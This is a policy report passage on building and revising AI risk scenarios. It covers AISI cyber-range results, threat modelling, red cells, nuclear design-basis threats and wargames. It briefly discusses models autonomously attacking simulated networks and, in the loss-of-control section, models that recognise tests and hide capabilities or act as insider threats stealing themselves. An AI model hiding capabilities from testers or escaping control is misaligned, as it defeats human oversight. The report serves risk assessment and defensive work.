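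There is little published material to copy from. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has put a template safety framework into the public domain. Its risk assessment section has headings for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, but none for scenarios. Scenarios would presumably go under identification, as they do in the Code.

Developers' frameworks also contain material that resembles scenarios. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) describes a model at this threshold as able to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. This covers what the model does and what kind of system it attacks, but to turn it into a scenario, the developer would have to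 add who is using the model, how they got access and what harm follows. The threshold would still work well in the bottom row of level 2, because the company has to measure it anyway.

### How a cyber assumption dated between April and December 2026

The level 2 assumption in the table, that a person has to guide the model through a well-secured network, was reasonable in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. In that month it published the first complete success on one of them:

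| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company network | 3 of 10 |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | The same newer version | Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy: a hardened company network | 11 of 11 finished runs |
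| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a simulated network attack with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them, and could not say whether well-defended systems were safe.

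The May results came about a month later (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The first version of Mythos Preview had failed on Cooling Tower. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of the ranges, so the ability was not confined to one company. The Decoder noted that AISI was already building harder tests with active defences.

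The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted weak path, and the models found their own way in. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

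GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

A developer who wants to use this result has to look at the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three that made the attack easier, and each matters differently for the hospitals:

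- **The safeguards were off.** AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. They do apply to criminals who have bypassed the safeguards completely, which is what the scenario assumes.
- **A setup error gave the model extra access at the start.** This matters less for step 4, which begins inside the network anyway. The developer should still check how much further in the model started than the criminals would.
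- **No security team was watching.** None of these results shows what happens when defenders notice the attack and respond. A hospital with staff on watch at night might still stop it.

The developer's assumption lasted less than eight months. It used "well secured" to cover both networks that are hard to break into and networks that somebody is defending. The evidence now contradicts the assumption only for the first kind, so the new version should separate the two.

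The three levels also aged at different speeds. The level 3 test was probably too easy by May, when a model completed 6 of 10 runs on a similar network. Level 2 failed in December. These results don't change level 1, in which criminals extort hospitals that are slow to install updates. If the developer had spent as long on its test specification as the Pentagon spent on a Detailed View, it would have finished between April 2027 and April 2028.

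### When the Code requires an update

The Code has no separate rule for updating scenarios. Measure 7.6, in the text that Zacherl reproduces, requires a developer to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Measure gives examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer itself listed in the report has come about.
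- The model's abilities have changed materially or are about to, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it runs.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in a materially different way.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because the tests no longer reflect reality or much better test methods exist.

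An update on these grounds requires another full risk assessment, including the scenarios, although the developer need not redo the parts that are still appropriate. If a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish.

Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour are unchanged since the last report, a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier safe model for every identified risk. Each update must include a changelog with a version number, a date, and what changed and why. The developer must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming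 it.

The six-month rule alone would have done little to keep the hospital scenario current. If a developer had reported at the end of April 2026, its next reports would have been due at the end of October and the end of April 2027. The Zero Energy results came out in between. If the developer had not changed its model, the first exception would also have released it from the October report. That exception depends only on whether the model has changed, but a scenario can also go out of date because attackers, hospitals or other companies' models have changed.

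The developer then has to rely on the triggers, and the first is the hardest to dispute. If the Model Report says that the case for accepting the risk fails once a model takes over a well-secured network without help, there is little room to deny that the December results meet that condition, even if a competitor built the model. With a vaguer condition, the developer could debate for months whether anything had been "materially undermined". Developers have a reason to keep their conditions vague, since a precise one can force a new assessment at an inconvenient time. A reviewer should check whether each condition names an event that outsiders could also observe.

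The changelog is a good place to prevent the drift that spoiled the Pentagon's comparisons. There should be one master copy of each scenario, and any team that adapts it should record which version it started from. For the hospitals, the log might look like this:

| Version | Date | Level | Change | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | April 2026 | All | First version | |
| 1.1 | May 2026 | 3 | Harder test network | A model completed 6 of 10 attacks on a similar network |
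| 1.2 | December 2026 | 2 | Removed the assumption that a person must guide the model through a well-secured network; added the assumption that nobody is defending it | Two models took over a hardened network unaided, with no defenders present |

Version 1.1 might not require a new Model Report, because a test can become too easy without the risk becoming unacceptable. Version 1.2 would require one if the developer had listed the level 2 condition in its report.

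## Modelling the adversary and staffing a red cell

The hospital scenario describes its attackers, in one row of a table, as a dozen criminals who have extorted companies before but can't find new software flaws themselves. Much of the scenario depends on that description. A more skilled gang would need the model less, and a richer one could keep trying after the AI company closed the gang's first ten accounts.

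Armed forces use a red cell to think through how an adversary would act. Someone first has to describe the adversary, find people who can think like it and decide what information they may see, and someone has to be ready to listen to their findings.

### Describing the adversary

A usable description covers what the adversary wants, has and knows, and what holds it back. For the hospital criminals, it might look like this (the details are invented):

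| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aims | Money within a few weeks; no wish to kill patients, because deaths bring more police | They will look for hospitals that can pay quickly |
| Resources | Two people who operate the model, ten accounts, €50,000, three months | They can afford many failed attempts |
| Knowledge | Long experience of extortion, little of hospital networks | The model has to supply what they lack, so a tester must not supply it instead |
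| Limits | No contacts inside a hospital; they give up on a target after about a week | Good defences may only send them to another hospital |

The criminals' limits are easy to leave out of the table, but without them the modelled criminals never give up, so no safeguard looks worth having. Each entry also needs evidence or a label marking it as a guess. A police investigator could probably correct the table in an hour.

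### An enemy who is too weak, or too strong

Planners often imagine an enemy too much like themselves, a mistake called mirror-imaging. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which is made up of outside advisers to the US defense secretary, lists this among the typical failures of red teams that play an adversary, along with having too few resources to give the Blue team an interesting fight. The Board also criticises standard intelligence assessments for extrapolating only a little from what analysts have seen. An AI developer who bases its description of criminals on last year's incident reports would also be extrapolating too little.

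An enemy can also be too weak because the plan needs it to behave in a certain way. In May 1942 the Japanese navy wargamed its plan to attack Midway. Somebody asked how the Japanese carriers would respond if an American carrier force appeared on their flank. The answer was vague and nobody prepared for this, although it happened in the battle. Many officers thought the plan underestimated the Americans, but they did not speak up.

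The Japanese planners of the Pearl Harbor attack, which the Board also discusses, overestimated what the US fleet could do and underestimated American resolve. They feared that the fleet would attack their flank as they moved south, although their own intelligence service knew that it lacked the tankers and supply ships to do so. They also expected the raid to break American morale and lead to a compromise. A single label such as "capable adversary" would hide both mistakes, so it is better to judge each field of the adversary description separately.

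The CIA's Team B exercise of 1976 mostly overestimated Soviet strength. Critics had accused the agency of underestimating the Soviet Union, and its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts write rival estimates from the same secret evidence. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. It argued that the analysts had assumed Soviet leaders wanted a stable nuclear balance, as Americans did, when those leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

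Team B's view of Soviet thinking had some merit. Warsaw Pact war plans that came to light after the Cold War included early use of nuclear weapons. Its claims about equipment were much less reliable. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed such a system anyway. If missing evidence counts as a sign of a hidden weapon, nothing can show that the enemy is weaker than feared. Team B had thought the CIA underestimated the Soviet threat, but a 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise.

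The organisers had deliberately picked panel members who were more pessimistic about the Soviet threat than the CIA was. This was a reasonable way to get a strong challenge to the CIA's estimate, but it was poorly suited to improving that estimate because nobody on the panel had a reason to argue for the lower number.

The Defense Science Board uses "team B" as a label for people who offer an alternative interpretation. A similar commission in 1998 reread the intelligence on ballistic missiles and reached different conclusions about the threat. The Board praises it for having perhaps the greatest effect of any outside red team on the missile defence programme. Donald Rumsfeld had chaired that commission, and by 2003 he was the defense secretary whom the Board advised. Influence is also a poor measure of a red team's quality, since Team B was itself very influential.

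The simplest protection for an AI developer is to write two versions of the adversary, one as weak and one as strong as the evidence allows. If both versions lead to the same decision about the model, the developer can stop arguing about the criminals' exact skills. If they lead to different decisions, the developer knows which field of the table needs more research.

### Choosing the people and what they may see

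The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes the red cell, which plays an adversary, from the "red team", which challenges an organisation's own plans and assumptions. The two jobs suit different people. Someone who has spent years investigating extortion gangs may play such a gang very well but be unable to critique a company's statistics.

The Defense Science Board warns that many very talented people lack the temperament for either job, and regards imagination as particularly desirable. Members of its task force had served on red teams themselves, and recalled that they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective. It also suggests treating access to Blue's secrets as something to vary on purpose. Three of its examples show how much the right amount depends on the enemy:

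| Red cell | Members | What they could see | Enemy they could stand in for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Navy programme on the security of its missile submarines | Highly competent specialists | The details of the submarine programme | A rival who has learned almost everything |
| British team on US missile defence | UK citizens only | Unclassified US sources and all foreign ones, with no contact with the American side | A foreign state that works from open information |
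| Countermeasures Hands-On Program, also on missile defence | About six young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees | Nothing classified about the system | A country with modest technical means |

(The last column is an interpretation of the Board's descriptions.)

The third group is the most instructive for AI. The Pentagon worried that its experts were overlooking simple ways to defeat a missile defence, so it gave the problem to people with no special knowledge. They used commercial software and standard machine tools to design countermeasures, and some of the countermeasures worked in flight tests. It is easier to recruit an amateur than to have a specialist in AI security play one, because the specialist will find it hard to forget what specialists know.

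Appendix 3.4 of the Code lists suitable qualifications for the people who test models, such as a PhD or three years' work in a relevant field, but the Code has no equivalent list for the people who imagine the attackers. For the hospital scenario, a good cell might include a former police investigator, someone who has negotiated with extortionists, and a hospital's network manager. They could work with an engineer who knows what the model can do, as long as the engineer does not write the criminals' plan.

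Independence is harder to get right than access. A red cell that depends on the programme it criticises tends to work out what the sponsor wants to hear, while one that is too detached becomes, in the Board's phrase, "just another sideline critic". Micah Zenko, who studied red teams in armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies for his book *Red Team* (2015), wants them to understand how the organisation works without sharing its way of thinking. For the Board, this means regular contact with Blue, with both sides expecting Blue to end up with a better plan.

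The UK Ministry of Defence has moved partly away from independent red teams. Its 2021 handbook replaced a guide about them and concentrates on a "red team mindset", meaning quick techniques that people apply to their own work every day. Formal teams take time to set up, and the ministry thinks they may be too slow for fast-moving problems. AI developers could make the same complaint, but the handbook also warns that people defer to authority and look to each other when they are uncertain, and both pressures are strongest inside the team that wants to release a model. The ministry still prefers a separate red team for complex problems that allow several hours of work, and a scenario that supports the release of a model for months should get one too.

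### Who hears the findings

The Board could not tell whether the young engineers' countermeasures had much impact on the missile defence programme, even after the flight tests. The submarine programme did better and had been running for about 30 years by 2003. It had steady funding and access to a senior official outside its own management who could order corrections. Zenko likewise treats the support of the person in charge as the first condition for a useful red team.

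In Britain, an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gives independent advice directly to the defence secretary, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023). The American record is less encouraging. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) describes a 2002 exercise in which the staff who had developed the ideas under test also oversaw the red cell. By 2008 the Defense Science Board was again urging the Pentagon to use red teams at every level (*New Threats Must Drive Big DoD Changes*, 2009), so its 2003 advice had presumably not been widely followed.

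A red cell at an AI company may have nobody suitable to report to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, and seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only the published frameworks, and some companies may do more in practice.

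The Code offers a partial remedy. One way to satisfy its Measure 8.1 is to make at least one senior executive who is not involved in research or product development responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management. That executive's position would be similar to that of the official who heard about weaknesses in the submarines. A red cell that reports to this executive has a better chance of being heard than one that reports to the head of product.

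### How a regulator revised an official enemy

The closest precedent for AI developers comes from nuclear power. Private companies run American nuclear plants and pay for their guards, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells them what kind of attack the guards must be able to resist. This "design basis threat" sets the number of attackers, their weapons and training, the size of a vehicle bomb and any help from an insider. The full details are secret. The NRC does not claim that it is the worst attack possible. Under a rule from 1967, when officials were worried about Cuba, plants need not defend against an "enemy of the United States".

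The NRC revised the threat in April 2003, in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reconstructs how. The NRC's threat analysts studied terrorist attacks around the world and put each weapon or tactic through a series of questions:

- What kind of group had used it, and does that group operate in the United States?
- Had this happened in a stable country or in the middle of a civil war?
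- How often had it happened, and could terrorists buy the weapon on the open or black market?
- Had anyone used it against a target as well guarded as a nuclear plant?

GAO considered this process generally logical and well defined, and an AI developer could adopt the questions almost unchanged. The trouble started in January 2003, when the analysts sent out a draft for comment. They went on studying the intelligence while they negotiated with the people who would have to pay for the defences. The industry's association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected to three items in particular:

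| Item in the draft | The industry's objections | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle bomb | Such a large bomb was improbable, the authorities would probably detect it, and some sites lacked the land to keep it at a safe distance | The analysts reduced it to the size that the industry had proposed, and the commissioners agreed |
| Weapons | One would cost $1 million to $7 million per site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year; such weapons pointed to an enemy of the United States | The analysts dropped several, and the commissioners then removed two more |
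| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | The analysts kept it; the commissioners let plants reduce the likelihood through checks on employees |

The NRC's analysts said that one of the two weapons the commissioners removed had been common in terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. The Department of Energy, which guards comparable sites, kept some weapons in its official threat description that the NRC left out of its own.

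NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed the draft because of further analysis and what it was reasonable to ask of the plants, not because of the industry's objections. GAO found that the process "created the appearance" of industry influence, though it did not accuse the officials of lying. It also noted that the analysts had adopted the industry's changes although the intelligence had not changed. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, who led the watchdog group POGO, told Congress that GAO had detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence", which is stronger than GAO's own wording.

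GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what private guards can handle, but objected that they had no explicit criteria for doing so. The memorandum recording their decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons, and the commissioners relied on different arguments in their individual votes.

In its reply, the regulator (NRC, 2006) rejected "any implication of arbitrariness" and argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement. It considered the voting record a sufficient explanation. It had asked for comments in parallel with drafting to improve security quickly after the attacks, and had since returned to drafting first and consulting afterwards.

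GAO now lists its recommendations as implemented. The threat analysts give senior managers an initial assessment before dealing with industry comments, which another branch evaluates first. The evidence that the second recommendation was implemented is weaker. GAO had asked for explicit criteria on what is reasonable for private guards. It cites a 2007 rule that added cyberattacks and other items to the threat, and clarified that the Cuba provision was aimed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. GAO does not mention any criteria for weighing cost.

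The NRC at least had separate groups for analysing the threat, paying for the defences and making the final decision. An AI developer does all three, so nobody outside can see whether it made the modelled attacker weaker between drafts. The developer can fix much of this by keeping a dated first description of the attacker, written before anyone estimates the cost of stopping it, and by labelling every later change as "new evidence" or "cost". It can legitimately decide that some attackers are too expensive to stop, but it should then record that as a risk it accepts and leave the attacker as capable as the evidence suggests.

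### Why a weak attacker on paper allows weaker tests

Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do during a test. Appendix 3.2 of the Code, as Zacherl reproduces it, requires testers to be at least as good at this as the people who would misuse the model in the scenario. How the scenario describes those people therefore affects how hard the company must try when it tests its own model.

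If the developer describes the hospital attackers as amateurs who type questions into a chat window, testers need only type questions too, and the model may well look harmless. If the description instead includes two competent operators with hacking tools and €50,000, the testers need similar tools and enough computing time for many attempts. The same model could then complete several steps of the attack, even though the developer changed only the description of the attackers.

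The Code has two safeguards against this. Whoever the attacker is, it requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, and testers must match the tools and software that customers are expected to use with the model. A developer therefore can't justify a weak test just on the grounds that the attacker is weak. But companies can argue at length about what counts as state of the art, while an outsider can easily check whether the testers had the same tools and budget as the criminals.

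The developer's incentives resemble those of the nuclear industry, because each skill it adds to the attacker makes testing more expensive and the result more alarming. A reviewer should find the strongest misuse actor in the scenarios for a risk and ask whether at least one round of testing used an attacker as capable as that actor. If the strongest actor in every scenario is a lone amateur, the reviewer should ask who removed the stronger actors.

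### The Code's own reference attacker

For one kind of attack, the theft of a model, the Code itself describes an adversary that developers must plan for. Measure 6.1 requires each developer to name the attackers that its security must withstand, including "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

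This works much like a design basis threat. Every developer has to meet the same minimum, and none can save money by assuming a less capable thief. Specifying the adversary also makes failure visible. At one nuclear site that GAO visited, mock attackers who stayed within the official limits got into the protected area in all three exercises. The owner spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and the NRC concluded from a second inspection that the site could adequately defend itself.

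An official threat standard can also lead defenders to stop looking for attackers beyond the number it specifies. In two exercises during the first inspection at that site, guards counted as many attackers as the standard contained and then left their outer positions, which covered a gap the attackers had made in the perimeter. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to resist an attack depends on how closely the attack resembles the official one. The NRC has since approved tougher exercises, but only for plants that volunteer after clearly winning the first two.

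A fixed definition of the attacker also goes out of date, and the Code's is from July 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the undefended Zero Energy range had a median cost of $168. At that price, the reference attackers' €1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs, even at one dollar to the euro. Ten professionals with that kind of help pose a different threat from ten without it, and the definition does not settle which a developer has to resist.

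The Code also defines outsiders and insiders separately. Developers have to consider both, as well as any "other expected threat actors", which would include hostile states if a developer expects them. But the Code doesn't require them to consider an outside group helped by someone on the developer's staff, which the nuclear standard includes. Developers should add this combination themselves.

Misuse scenarios, such as the attack on the hospitals, have no reference attacker. The AI Office could usefully publish one for each compulsory risk where an attacker makes sense, and review it every few months. Developers could test against it as a common case and then against attackers they devise themselves, as the Pentagon now expects its analysts to do. Without that second requirement, companies would probably prepare only for the published attacker.

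### Risks without a human enemy

In the military model, somebody wants the harm to happen. This is true of the hospital scenario and of most scenarios about weapons or manipulation, but not of accidents, which the Code includes under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A laboratory technician who trusts a wrong answer from an AI model has no hostile aim for a red cell to adopt. The other kind of red team, which attacks a plan's assumptions, is more useful for accidents. It can ask which steps depend on a tired person noticing a mistake, and what happens if nobody notices it.

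Role-play is also little help with harms that build up slowly across many people. The Code lists risks to public mental health and from discrimination as examples for developers to consider. These harms can arise without anyone intending them, and they have no clear starting point as an attack does. Surveys, interviews with ordinary users and community consultations, which the Code suggests as ways of gathering information, suit these risks much better than a red cell.

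Loss of control is the hardest case, because the possible adversary is the model itself. People who play the model have to guess its goals, and will probably give it human motives such as ambition or resentment. This is mirror-imaging again, but there are no defectors or captured documents to correct it. Having another language model play the part might only replace one set of guesses with another. More generally, Stelling and colleagues found developers' safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with many frameworks describing research directions instead of measures.

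The submarine programme offers a better starting point than role-play. It judged threats by what was physically possible and operationally realistic, without relying on theories about Soviet culture. A developer can similarly list which systems a model has permission to use, what it could change there and who would notice, before considering why it might try. The Code's security rules already partly follow this approach. They define "insider threats" to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees, so a developer has to protect a model from theft by the model itself.

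Eventually, though, somebody has to estimate how likely a model is to do these things, and they may be tempted to repeat Team B's error. A model that behaves well in every test might be safe, or it might have recognised the tests and be hiding what it can do. The Code requires testers to minimise the second possibility. But if testers treat good behaviour as a sign of skilful deception, no result could reassure them, just as no empty stretch of ocean could have reassured Pipes's panel. The developer can at least write down before testing which results would count as evidence against deception. Unlike the panel, it can also run the same adversary again under different conditions and examine the model's internal workings.

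## Designing and running the game

The hospital scenario still assumes that nobody defends the network during the attack, and no test has checked this. Running the model on more simulated networks would not test the assumption, because the outcome depends on what a hospital's network manager does after noticing something odd at night, and on how the criminals react. A wargame puts people in both roles and has them make these decisions.

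### From a sponsor's question to a report

GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD’s Wargaming Efforts* (2023) describes the process that the Pentagon's wargames mostly follow. An official with a problem (the sponsor) requests a game and generally pays for it. A Pentagon team, an outside research centre or a contractor designs and runs the game, records and analyses the moves, and sends the sponsor a report. The sponsor then decides whether to use the results.

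Some games take a few people a few hours. Others, such as a US Navy game about supplying a scattered fleet, take months to prepare. More than 200 people from over 40 organisations attended that game in May 2022. Most awards from the Pentagon's special fund for wargames were between $200,000 and $500,000.

The sponsor's question should determine the design. A developer who wants to know how much a night watch at the hospital would help should play the same attack with and without one, and change as little else as possible. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg studied escalation this way, comparing the discussions of players who had lost a drone with those of players who had lost a crewed aircraft. A developer looking for attacks nobody has thought of should instead give Red as much freedom as possible, even if this makes the games hard to compare.

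Many wargames exist only to teach, and their rules need not be realistic as long as the players practise making decisions. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), see nothing wrong with that. The problem arises when someone uses a teaching game as evidence, as an AI company could easily do by running an exercise to train its staff and then citing the result in its Model Report.

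Organisations also lose wargame results. GAO found that parts of the Pentagon did not record some results and did not share others, and several officials who worked on wargames did not know that a central repository existed.

### Format, information and rulings

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, compare the main formats. With the usual form of matrix game added, the choice looks like this:

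| Format | What happens | Time and use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seminar or decision game | Players read about a situation, say what they would do and explain why; their decisions need not have consequences | One or two hours; good for collecting opinions |
| Tabletop exercise | Players take roles and go through a scenario in a few turns; one facilitator can often make all the rulings | A few hours to a day; good for finding gaps in a plan |
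| Matrix game | A player states an action and why it should work, others argue against it, and an umpire weighs the arguments and often rolls a die | A few hours; good where nobody has reliable numbers |
| Full-scale wargame | Several teams play for days, with many umpires and notetakers | Months to a year of planning; good for complex interactions |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "matrix game" a little differently, to mean a game that scores each action in a grid, for instance by the resources behind it. "Free play" means that the teams choose their own moves instead of following a script. It is not a separate format, since a tabletop exercise can have a lot of it or almost none.

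The designer also decides what each team can see. If everyone sees the whole board, the game is quick and easy to discuss, but a cyberattack makes little sense when the defenders can watch the attackers plan it. To hide information, the control group has to tell each team only what it would notice. This takes more staff and is harder online, where Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it difficult to follow a game spread over many video chats and private messages.

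Rulings on players' moves can come from experts or from fixed rules. Experts can deal with any move, but only if they know the subject. One official told GAO about an outside research centre whose staff could not rule properly on moves because they did not know enough about certain underwater capabilities. Fixed rules apply equally to all players, but any mistake in their numbers is repeated each time they are used. Cancian and colleagues considered borrowing an existing game in which an American F-35 and a Chinese J-20 each have a 50 percent chance of destroying the other when they attack. In most real conflicts, air forces have lost aircraft on less than 1 percent of flights. The game works well for teaching officers, but its numbers would have badly distorted a study of how long an air force lasts.

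Guides disagree about who should play Red. Some recommend intelligence analysts, who know the adversary, and others recommend people with operational experience, who are better at making a realistic plan. Organisers also choose whether the game's designers or outsiders will play. Designers play quickly and make few blunders, but after several games they tend to settle on one favourite strategy for each side. Cancian and colleagues found that most of the outsiders' new ideas were worse than the designers' strategies, but a few were better.

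### The Baltic and Taiwan games

RAND's games about a Russian invasion of the Baltic states and CSIS's games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan are probably the most useful public examples, because their designers made different choices:

| | RAND: the Baltic states | CSIS: Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Played from summer 2014 to early spring 2015 | Published in January 2023, about a war in 2026 |
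| Question | Can NATO stop an invasion after about a week's warning? | Would an invasion succeed, at what cost, and what most affects the result? |
| Map | Hexagons 10 km across | Hexagons of about 600 km for air and sea, 30 km for land |
| Rulings | A group of experts in every game, using rules and combat tables | Rules and combat tables, with umpires for unexpected moves |
| Number of games | "Multiple" | 24 |
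| Result | Russian forces reached Tallinn, Riga or both within 36 to 60 hours | The invasion failed in most scenarios, with heavy losses on all sides |

RAND used a wargame because the existing computer models did not suit the Baltic states, where a few units would move quickly across a largely empty landscape. Nobody had well-developed plans for either side, so the designers needed experts to invent some. Shlapak and Johnson report in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* that Red, the Russian side, usually sent its main force towards Riga and a smaller one through north-eastern Estonia to Tallinn. NATO's light infantry could neither stop the Russian armour nor retreat fast enough to escape it.

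The team then played with stronger NATO forces and concluded that about seven brigades, three of them with heavy armour, might prevent a quick defeat. It also learned from the games that those brigades would need other support, such as artillery. In one game an American armoured brigade tried to slow the Russian advance and then pull back, but it had too little artillery to cover its retreat. Red destroyed the battalion on one flank and forced the rest to withdraw.

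CSIS wanted to play many times, so each game had to fit into one day. Each turn therefore covered three and a half days of war, which let players get through several weeks of fighting but meant they could not adjust their orders each day in response to losses. The designers also made the biggest political decisions themselves. They decided before each game whether and when Japan would join the war, so that they could compare the possibilities.

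Most of the rules come from historical data or weapons tests. To work out how many supersonic missiles hit a group of ships, for example, the team assumed that:

- 15 percent of the missiles fail at launch or soon after.
- The ships fire two interceptors at each of the others. Each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting, so at least one hits 91 percent of the time.
- 10 percent of the missiles have faulty guidance and miss.
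- Jamming and last-minute defences are 70 percent effective.

The team turned these figures into a table, which players use by rolling a 20-sided die for every 25 missiles. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 one hit, 14 to 17 two and 18 or 19 three, while a 20 destroys the whole group. In the team's example, Chinese bombers attack three American ships with four salvoes of 25 missiles. The rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, which make three hits and put all three ships out of action.

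### What repetition and published rules add

In one of the 24 Taiwan games, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet in a single turn. Later games with other strategies showed that this result was a fluke, but anyone who had seen only that game would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless.

Repetition also helped the designers learn which assumptions mattered. After several games they noticed that the outcome depended heavily on whether a particular American missile could hit moving ships. They could not settle this from published sources, so they played it both ways. In total they ran three games with the most likely assumptions and 21 with at least one assumption changed.

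Twenty-four games are still very few. The team had identified 25 uncertain assumptions, and even with only two possible values for each, there are 2^25 combinations, or about 33.6 million. Most of the 21 varied games changed several assumptions at once, and the players' habits also differed. The players in one game fired their missiles as fast as they could, while those in another saved them. The two games also assumed different levels of skill in Taiwan's army, but the difference in missile use should not be attributed to that. A developer who can run only a few games should change one thing at a time.

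Few organisations design their games to build on one another, according to CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. CSIS has at least gone on to a related question. It conceded in its 2023 report that China might blockade Taiwan instead of invading it, and later ran 26 games about a blockade, which Cancian and Heginbotham describe in *Lights Out?*.

Published rules let outsiders find mistakes, whereas an expert's verbal ruling would give them nothing to check. CSIS's missile table gives the chance of two hits as 15 percent, but a roll of 14 to 17 covers four of the 20 numbers, which is 20 percent. A larger discrepancy is that multiplying the four assumptions together gives about half a hit per 25 missiles, while the table gives about one on average, even without counting the roll that destroys the whole group. The team may have had good reasons for making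 the table deadlier, but because the rules are published, a reader can ask for them.

Neither team published everything. CSIS wrote in its summary that the same rules applied from the first game to the last, but in its chapter on method that they changed slightly as players offered corrections. It also had to keep some of its models private until a security review. More importantly, RAND's public report on its Baltic study did not mention that the stronger NATO force had faced a Russian force 60 to 80 percent larger than the original one, which makes RAND's recommendation considerably more convincing. *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) disclosed this in response to the analyst Michael Kofman, who had criticised the study that year, partly because he thought Red had missed its best plan, an attack through Belarus to cut the Baltic states off from Poland. The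 paper replied that several Red teams had tried something similar.

### Games about AI

The most thoroughly documented game about AI is Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed and ran. Their paper covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Two teams play states and two play technology companies, all trying to develop extremely powerful AI. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and allocates its research effort, without knowing what the others will do. The facilitator then decides what happens.

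The facilitators noticed that companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. They also saw teams steal each other's AI models or research secrets in nearly every game. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals, which was hard to achieve.

These patterns are weaker evidence than one would expect from 43 games. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They also had to rule on questions such as how safe a new AI system turned out to be, so a finding that races end badly may partly reflect their own expectations. They acknowledge these biases. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games and relied on memory and on reports they had written for some clients for much of the rest. The game was mainly meant to teach people about AI risk, and it was probably more useful for that than for measuring anything.

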